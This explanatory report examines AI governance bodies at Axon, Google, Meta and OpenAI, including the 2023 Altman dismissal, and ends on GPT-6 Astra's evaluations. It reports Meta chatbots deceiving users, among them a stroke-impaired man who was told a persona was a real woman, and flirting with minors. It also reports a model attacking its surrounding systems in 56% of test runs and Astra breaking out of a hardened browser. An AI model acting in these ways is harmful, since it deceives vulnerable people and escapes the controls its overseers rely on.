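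Smith's own commitment seems to matter more. On face recognition, the board told him to hold off on a technology that he also thought had technical problems. But he had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019, when he described them in his book *The End of Killing* (Fortune, 2022). Friedman called the armed drone "one of his dreams". Smith may have found it easier to forgo revenue from face recognition than to give up an idea he believed would save children's lives.

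In 2019 the board's report asked Axon to reply publicly, and Smith's reply became a commitment that journalists could check years later. In 2022 Smith announced the school plan when the board was only beginning its report on ION, so he could present the idea to the public before anyone had read the case against it.

The threat of resignations did not stop Smith from announcing the drone, even though he could have foreseen that some members would leave. The resignations may have had more effect. An eight-to-four vote in private had not stopped the drone, but Axon paused it within days of the public dispute. The announcement had drawn widespread criticism before anyone resigned, so the members can't take all the credit for the pause. But their departure made it much harder for Smith to say that he was developing the drone responsibly and with expert advice.

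Resignation has the most force when many members leave together and can explain why. Axon's board members were bound by non-disclosure agreements, but they were free to criticise the drone because Smith had announced it, and they published their analysis of ION in January 2023. If Axon had developed the weapon quietly, they could have resigned but not told the public why.

Board members can use resignation as a sanction only once. Those who resigned from Axon's board lost their access to its engineers and plans, and the company replaced them with a council that publishes less. Friedman thought they had no choice, since the work depended on trust. Staying might have preserved some influence over face recognition, but it would also have lent their names to a company that had just ignored its own rules for consulting them.

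### How Google decides now

When Google ended its 2019 council, it promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but its own staff conduct the formal reviews of its new AI models. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, described two internal councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King, compares research and projects with Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

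These councils apply rules that the company can change. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Reviewers could then no longer cite that promise as a reason to reject a project.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework governs the most serious risks. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The levels cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Staff test models for early signs that the models are approaching a level, and plan a response. If a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable, and an internal governance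 body must accept it before the model's general release.

The February 2025 version of Google's framework named DeepMind councils and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve the response. It did not specify which had to agree, or whether a chief executive could overrule them. OpenAI's framework is clearer, giving the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. Google has revised its framework repeatedly, so these arrangements may have changed.

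Google publishes model cards, which summarise a model's abilities, limits and test results, but they can come out after the model does. In March 2025 Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published the model card. The company doesn't routinely publish the councils' recommendations or dissents, so outsiders can't tell from a model card whether a reviewer argued against the release.

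Internal reviewers can learn of a plan much earlier than Axon's board learned of the school drones, but they have more to lose by resigning in protest. Friedman and his colleagues gave up a part-time role and kept their university posts and other jobs. A Google employee who resigns over a release loses their salary and may still have to keep the reasons confidential.

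## Meta's Oversight Board and its chatbot rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given its Oversight Board the power to make binding decisions on whether a post comes down or stays up. The advisers at OpenAI, Google and Axon never had such power. But Meta's own staff approved the rules for its AI chatbots, and in August 2025 the news agency Reuters revealed that those rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

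### How a case reaches the Board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board in 2020. It chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other founding members. A committee of the Board now selects candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct but not for deciding a case against Meta, a protection that Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards in general. The trust also pays the Board's costs, and because it is irrevocable, Meta can't take back money it has already paid in.

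Users can appeal to the Board once Meta has rejected their complaint about a post, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The Board can't hear every appeal. According to its *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of ruling, all binding. In a standard case, members review Meta's decision in depth and add recommendations. Expedited rulings deal with urgent situations with real-world consequences. Summary rulings cover posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board had picked the case, so selection alone can be enough to get a mistake corrected. A count of overturned decisions would therefore include some that Meta had already reversed.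 Because the Board looks for hard cases, its rate of disagreement is also a poor measure of how often Meta gets ordinary posts wrong.

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Scottish councillor seemed to make inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and it stayed up. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that the Board ordered Meta to remove the video on 17 September 2026. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the reason as hate speech against refugees. The case was number 34 on the Board's list for 2026, which suggests that the Board takes up dozens of cases a year from networks with billions of users.

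### What Meta can decline

The Board also called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Meta had to take down the video but did not have to improve the safeguards. It must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them (Quartz, 2026).

| What is at issue | What the Board can do | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| A single post | Uphold or overturn Meta's decision | Carry out the ruling |
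| The rule or system behind the post | Recommend a change | Answer publicly |
| A broad policy question that Meta submits | Give an advisory opinion | Answer publicly |
| What Meta's chatbots may say to users | Publish research and general guidance | Nothing |

Meta follows much of the Board's advice. According to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), the Board's five-year report found that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a higher figure, 80% of 326 recommendations, but this is the share that Meta had committed to carrying out or to "exploring the feasibility" of carrying out. An appendix on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete and 49 in progress.

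In percentages like these, a small change to a notification and a rewritten policy each count as one recommendation. Some of the changes have been measurable. After the Board ruled on Iranian protest content in 2022, Instagram posts with a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%. Meta also tells users more often when it has removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. Over one year, the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

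The Board has less influence when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to change direction. In January 2025 he announced an overhaul of the company's content rules, complaining of "too much censorship". Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations. The new rules had been in force for months by April, when the Board responded with 17 recommendations (The Star, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025).

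### Whether the Board can rule on chatbots

The Board's binding decisions cover posts, not a chatbot's private replies to users. Neither Meta nor the Board appears to have announced that users can appeal against a chatbot's reply. The Board can review AI-generated material once somebody posts it, as with the councillor's video.

The Board's remit has grown in other ways. In late 2025 it decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement and agreed to review how Meta disables accounts. Both additions still concern what people post on Meta's networks and who may use them.

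The Board has turned to research on chatbots. In May 2026 it asked for public comments on how companies should govern chatbots used by 13- to 17-year-olds. The Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13* (2026) describes the result as a white paper with guidance for the industry, and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of chatbots but not Meta's own. In July the Board reported that leading models, including Meta's, refused requests to criticize repressive governments politically more than twice as often as they refused such requests about governments regarded as more democratic. It called this "censorship by proxy", according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

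Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes this work as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. According to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, Meta had praised the Board as a potential resource for the whole industry but had so far declined to let it formalise work with other companies.

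### The rules Meta's staff approved

Meta's chatbot rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used them to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Reuters disclosed the rules on 14 August 2025 in two stories, both reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They included sample lines for romantic roleplay with a minor, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could tell someone with advanced colon cancer that the usual treatment involves healing crystals, because Meta had no rule that information must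 be accurate.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romance with children, the company deleted them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on sexual roleplay with minors inconsistently. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had questioned and would not release the new version, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

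Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals. The passages on children had worked examples and an age limit, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. People can miss things in a 200-page document, and these standards described what Meta would tolerate, not the replies it preferred. Still, the passages on children were company policy if the approving departments read and accepted them, and if nobody read the passages closely, the approvals were a weak safeguard.

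The same doubt applies to the chief ethicist's approval. Chloé Bakalar was Meta's chief ethicist before becoming OpenAI's head of AI ethics, but Reuters did not say who approved the standards or when. It is also unknown whether the ethicist objected to anything, won changes to an earlier draft or had the power to refuse.

Princeton CITP's page *Chloé Bakalar* describes her job at Meta as working across the company to identify ethical problems and design tools for "responsible decision-making". But the ethicist was a Meta employee and approved the document alongside lawyers and policy staff who worked for the same executives. The approval is evidence that Meta's procedure included an ethicist. Outsiders would need to see what the ethicist wrote and what happened to it to know whether the company received independent advice.

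### Who decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over harm to children and obtained internal messages, some of which became public in January 2026. Most date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing chatbots designed as companions. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions with underage personas was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it.

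The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's recommendations, but the messages described in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) seem more mixed. One employee said that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from having romantic exchanges with underage personas, and to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers. He seems to have sided with Sinha and Davis on those points. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, however, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should stress choice and "non-censorship".

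The clearest evidence that Zuckerberg overruled staff is about parental controls. In March 2024 one employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a "Mark decision". None of the messages cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg, and a manager may invoke the chief executive's name to end an argument. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed to the limits Zuckerberg had supported.

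Two people told Reuters separately that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global policy, asked in an email whether sexual interaction with teenagers was "really what we want these products to be known for".

Meta had plenty of internal advice, including written advice from some of its most senior specialists. The reports don't mention the board of directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through a special class of shares, so directors who tried to overrule him would have risked their seats.

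Torrez's case went to trial, and in March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty, $375 million, according to Fortune (2026). The case covered Meta's statements about safety and the design of its apps more generally, so the verdict doesn't establish who approved the chatbot rules. But the trial did produce evidence of how well Meta enforced them. An expert witness for the state cited the company's own tests, in which its chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Better rules would not have prevented many of those failures, because the chatbots were already breaking the existing ones.

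### What changed for teenagers and adults

Meta announced temporary measures soon after the Reuters stories. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the company would train its chatbots to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and any discussion of self-harm, and would keep minors away from chatbots that users had designed for sexual roleplay. In January 2026, Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers entirely until a new version was ready.

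Avoiding the subject of self-harm is only part of a crisis-response policy. Avoidance lowers the chance that a chatbot will give a teenager dangerous information, but a teenager who brings up suicide still needs an answer, and an abrupt change of subject could feel like rejection.

Meta gave adults less protection. When the stories appeared, its rules still let chatbots give false information and have romantic roleplay with adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke, had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and he died three days later. The standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings.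 Meta declined to comment on his death.

### Would outside review have helped?

Giving the Oversight Board authority over individual chatbot replies would probably not have saved Wongbandue. Someone has to notice a problem before they can appeal. He believed he was writing to a woman who liked him, and his family discovered the messages only after his fall. A child flattered by a chatbot is no more likely to appeal, and nobody else can see the conversation. Public posts suit the Board's procedure better because the people they offend or misrepresent can report them.

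An advisory opinion would have been more useful. In late 2025 the Board accepted a request to advise on extending Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, to more countries. Meta could have submitted its chatbot standards in the same way before training models on them. The opinion would not have been binding, but Meta would have had to respond to it publicly. Its executives would have had to defend the passages on children to outsiders, and might well have deleted those passages first. However, the Board cannot advise on secret rules unless it is shown them, and that choice was Meta's.

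State governments have since obtained a different kind of outside review. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settlements over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on young people. Under the settlements, an independent auditor would have access to Meta's staff, systems and records and report to a committee of state attorneys general. Courts could enforce the terms, most of them for ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The agreement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced it.

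An auditor who can question engineers and inspect data doesn't have to wait for a user to appeal. But the settlement's main terms concern social media, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and stronger age checks. Torrez objected that the settlement left out protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

### The argument over the Board

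Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, credits Meta with accepting a level of public scrutiny "that other companies have not yet embraced". The comparison is fair, although he has an interest in the Board's survival. The Oversight Board explains its decisions and criticises Meta in public, while OpenAI's well-being council has published nothing under its own name. Carozza also argues that continuous review keeps human judgment in a system that increasingly relies on software to remove posts.

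The Board's slowness is a serious weakness. The councillor's video stayed up for about ten months, and the album containing it had more than 5,000 views. A false video can do most of its damage within days, so a ruling that arrives the following autumn mainly helps with later cases. The Board can expedite rulings in emergencies, but it takes so few cases a year that it can directly correct only a tiny share of Meta's mistakes. Faster rulings would also leave less time for public comments and careful reasons, which are a large part of what the Board adds.

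Cuts to Meta's funding may be a greater threat to the Board's future. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). People who spoke to the technology newsletter Platformer for *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said that Meta cut the budget significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. They also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

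In May 2026 Meta agreed to add enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* gives no amount, but Techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) cites Platformer's figure of $13 million, less than half of the earlier minimum for a single year. The trust protects members from losing their budget over one unwelcome ruling, but it can't make Meta renew the money. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies, which would first have to agree to obey it.

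## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, and Altman lacked the votes to replace them, unlike Mark Zuckerberg, who has enough votes at Meta to replace directors who defy him. But within five days the four had agreed to take Altman back, and three of them left the board.

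### A board that answered to no investor

At the time, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Altman had explained this structure to the US Senate that May, in testimony that OpenAI published. The nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and its directors had a legal duty to pursue safe AGI that benefits people broadly. The subsidiary could make money for investors and employees, up to a cap, as long as it served that mission. Independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they did not profit when its value rose.

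OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners who could vote its directors out. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the nonprofit's subsidiary but had no formal role in governing the nonprofit. At Anthropic, by contrast, outside trustees elect members of the board.

The board had six members at the start of November. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

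Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. The board had the power to do so all along, but Sutskever had not thought it feasible until several other directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Five days in November

On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, a Friday. OpenAI (2023) said in its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned in protest.

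Murati soon tried to rehire Altman, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman a job running a new AI laboratory and was willing to hire all of OpenAI's staff. He told Bloomberg on Monday that "surprises are bad," Fortune (2023) reported.

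More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati was the first to sign.

Trial exhibits show how quickly the directors' position collapsed. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Murati told him that things looked "directionally very bad" and that the board was convinced he had to go. Later that morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors seemed close to resigning, because Sutskever, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, had signed the staff letter calling for his return.

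The directors agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the new board, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever also lost his seat. Altman did not immediately get his seat back.

The crisis coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their OpenAI shares. Staff who expected money from the sale had a reason to want the company to recover quickly, though this doesn't show that money was why they signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about AI safety.

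### The Deployment Safety Board

In her fullest early public account, six months after the dismissal, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied to them outright (Fortune, 2024). Several examples that she and others have given concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI–Microsoft committee that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, which relied on Altman for at least some of its information about the committee's decisions.

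In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Campbell testified that this release, through Microsoft's Bing search engine, did not pose a great risk in itself. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed to get into the habit of following its safety procedures before its models became more dangerous, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

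*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports another example from Murati, who testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the committee. The lawyers had not done so, and Murati said she did not believe Altman was telling the truth.

The directors also complained that Altman had launched ChatGPT without telling them first, and they were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. TechCrunch reports that he misled one director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper implicitly criticising OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Newsday, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

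### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

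That account is compatible with what Toner and McCauley say about safety, although the two seem to conflict. The directors complained that they could not believe what Altman told them, including about safety checks. They don't seem to have thought that GPT-4 was about to hurt anyone, but a board that gets false information about harmless models has little reason to trust what it hears about a dangerous one.

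Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about a similar case, in which they alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Assuming this was true, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was charging Musk's side $1,500 an hour, but his argument doesn't depend on who paid him.

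It is harder to judge how thorough the review was. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that six people close to the inquiry claim it was set up to limit transparency. It also reports that WilmerHale produced no written report, so outsiders can't check what the firm concluded about each allegation or compare its findings with the committee's summary. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that the old directors had been right would have called their appointments into question. Still, their summary includes findings that favour the old board, and confirms that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman.

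### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath in the trial, held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Their evidence changed the account of Murati's role most. In public she had appeared to be a loyal deputy trying to bring Altman back. But she had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in the 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns added materially to the directors' own. She said that after the dismissal Murati showed no interest in telling her staff about this. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could decide the outcome herself.

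Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". In June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back. These positions may be consistent, since an executive can want her boss to change without wanting him dismissed. But they left the directors relying on evidence from someone who did not support the dismissal.

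Sutskever's testimony weakened the memo. He had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses because, he said, it hadn't occurred to him. He had believed what Murati told him about GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, but he did not know whether the committee had reviewed the model. Murati's own testimony is better evidence for one part of this allegation because she was describing what Altman had said to her, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without review.

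Altman denied lying to the old board. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he also called it an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification for it. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because Musk sued over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business.

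### Why the directors lost

The directors had no staff of their own to check what Altman told them, so they depended on managers for information, and much of their evidence came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear". The secrecy kept Altman from stopping the dismissal, but the directors also could not sound out the executives and employees whose support they would need the day after.

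The directors told employees and investors that Altman had not been candid, but not what he had said or why it mattered. Nadella asked the directors for specific incidents and got none. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* reports that he told the court the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company as closely tied to OpenAI as Microsoft.

The directors may have been trying to protect Murati, since the screenshots would probably have identified her as a source. But each side was waiting for the other to defend the dismissal. Murati wanted the directors to "legitimize" it before she would serve as interim chief executive, while Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that.

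A better explanation of the dismissal might have kept Shear and some of the staff on the directors' side, but Microsoft's offer would still have let employees leave together, keep working with Altman and continue much the same research. According to Courthouse News, Nadella also testified that Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also meant that the directors' duty to the mission became a reason to reverse the dismissal. They could disregard investors' losses, but not the possibility that nearly everyone who built OpenAI's models would move to a company that no nonprofit controlled. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, and that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Toner's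 position is coherent, since a nonprofit created to make AI safe might do better to close than to build AI under a leader its directors can't trust. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work if most of the staff had resumed it at Microsoft.

### Whether the reversal was right

Altman called the dismissal a "failure in governance", and Nadella called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". Both had an interest in his return, but WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever himself thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

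The directors' conduct after the dismissal gave the staff another reason to doubt them. Sutskever testified that within a day or two they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic take over the leadership. He opposed the merger, and recalled Toner as the most supportive of the directors. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. The directors may have seen a merger as a way to keep the research under people who shared their safety concerns, but employees could easily see it as handing the company to a competitor.

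On this view, the staff and Microsoft corrected a bad decision that nobody had the formal power to overturn. OpenAI had no shareholders who could replace the nonprofit's directors, and a lawsuit would have taken too long. The employees also knew the company better than its part-time directors did.

The way the board dismissed Altman is open to strong criticism. But even after a hasty dismissal, OpenAI could have investigated properly before anyone decided whether he should return. Instead, it brought him back first and investigated afterwards. Nearly all employees demanded his return, but they had not seen the directors' evidence. Their demand shows how much they wanted OpenAI to survive under Altman, but it doesn't show whether he had misled the board.

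Altman also agreed to return only if the old directors left and the new board was stable and "would work with me". WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes texts from that weekend in which he discussed new directors with Nadella and Taylor. Altman said that he had needed reassurance and that the old board had made the appointments itself. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire, and The American Bazaar reports that none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft proposed got a seat at first. Even so, a chief executive has more practical power when he negotiates over who will supervise him than when he waits for the directors' verdict.

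In March 2024 the new board added three directors who had experience running large organisations, including Fidji Simo, who later joined OpenAI as an executive. It also gave Altman back his seat and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline could help with one of the old board's problems by letting employees report false statements without relying on a director to collect screenshots.

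OpenAI's directors can still dismiss Altman, and after the 2025 restructuring the nonprofit can also replace the operating company's directors. But any director who considers dismissing him now knows that most of the staff once threatened to leave with him. The present Safety and Security Committee can delay a release without removing anyone, and this smaller power may be easier to use. If the Deployment Safety Board had reported its decisions directly to the directors in 2022, they would have known, without relying on Altman, that it had approved one enhancement and not three.

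## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, and included him as a member. OpenAI (2024) announced that Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, would lead it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. As a member of both, Altman would help write recommendations on his own company's safety practices and help decide whether to follow them.

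The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing those practices. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it then became an independent oversight committee under a new chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, while D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model, beginning with the reasoning model o1.

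| Date | Chair | Altman a member? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor | Yes | Recommend action to the full board |
| September 2024 | Kolter | No | Delay it, alongside the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter | No | Require safeguards or halt it |

### Its powers since October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and reviews safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require measures ranging from an extra safeguard to a halt on release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release."

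Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Under these rules, a model below High needs no special safeguards, and management may release a model at High or above once it is satisfied with the safeguards. The committee can stop either release even if the model meets the framework's requirements. It could object, for example, that the testing was rushed or that the model poses a danger the framework doesn't track.

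O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. But OpenAI now has to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so it can't remove that authority without telling them first. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions, including requirements that the Foundation approve in writing before the operating company, OpenAI Group, changes its mission or sells major assets, and that OpenAI's leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, so anyone who thinks the committee has failed can complain to that official.

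The mission-only rule for safety decisions comes from the same agreements. If a month's delay would make a model safer but cost shareholders a billion dollars, OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider that loss. The rule still allows some commercial reasoning, because directors could argue that the money would serve the mission by paying for safety research. It also applies to directors, while managers make most of the decisions. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, and Delaware's summary leaves unclear whether the rule applies when he approves a release as chief executive.

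### Astra's route to release

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, is the hardest test so far of the review process from the testers through the Safety Advisory Group and management to the committee.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in early August the company thought Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which would make it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI then ran more tests. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on it, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full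 control of a hardened operating system.

The Safety Advisory Group had mixed evidence on Astra's safeguards. In a test that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

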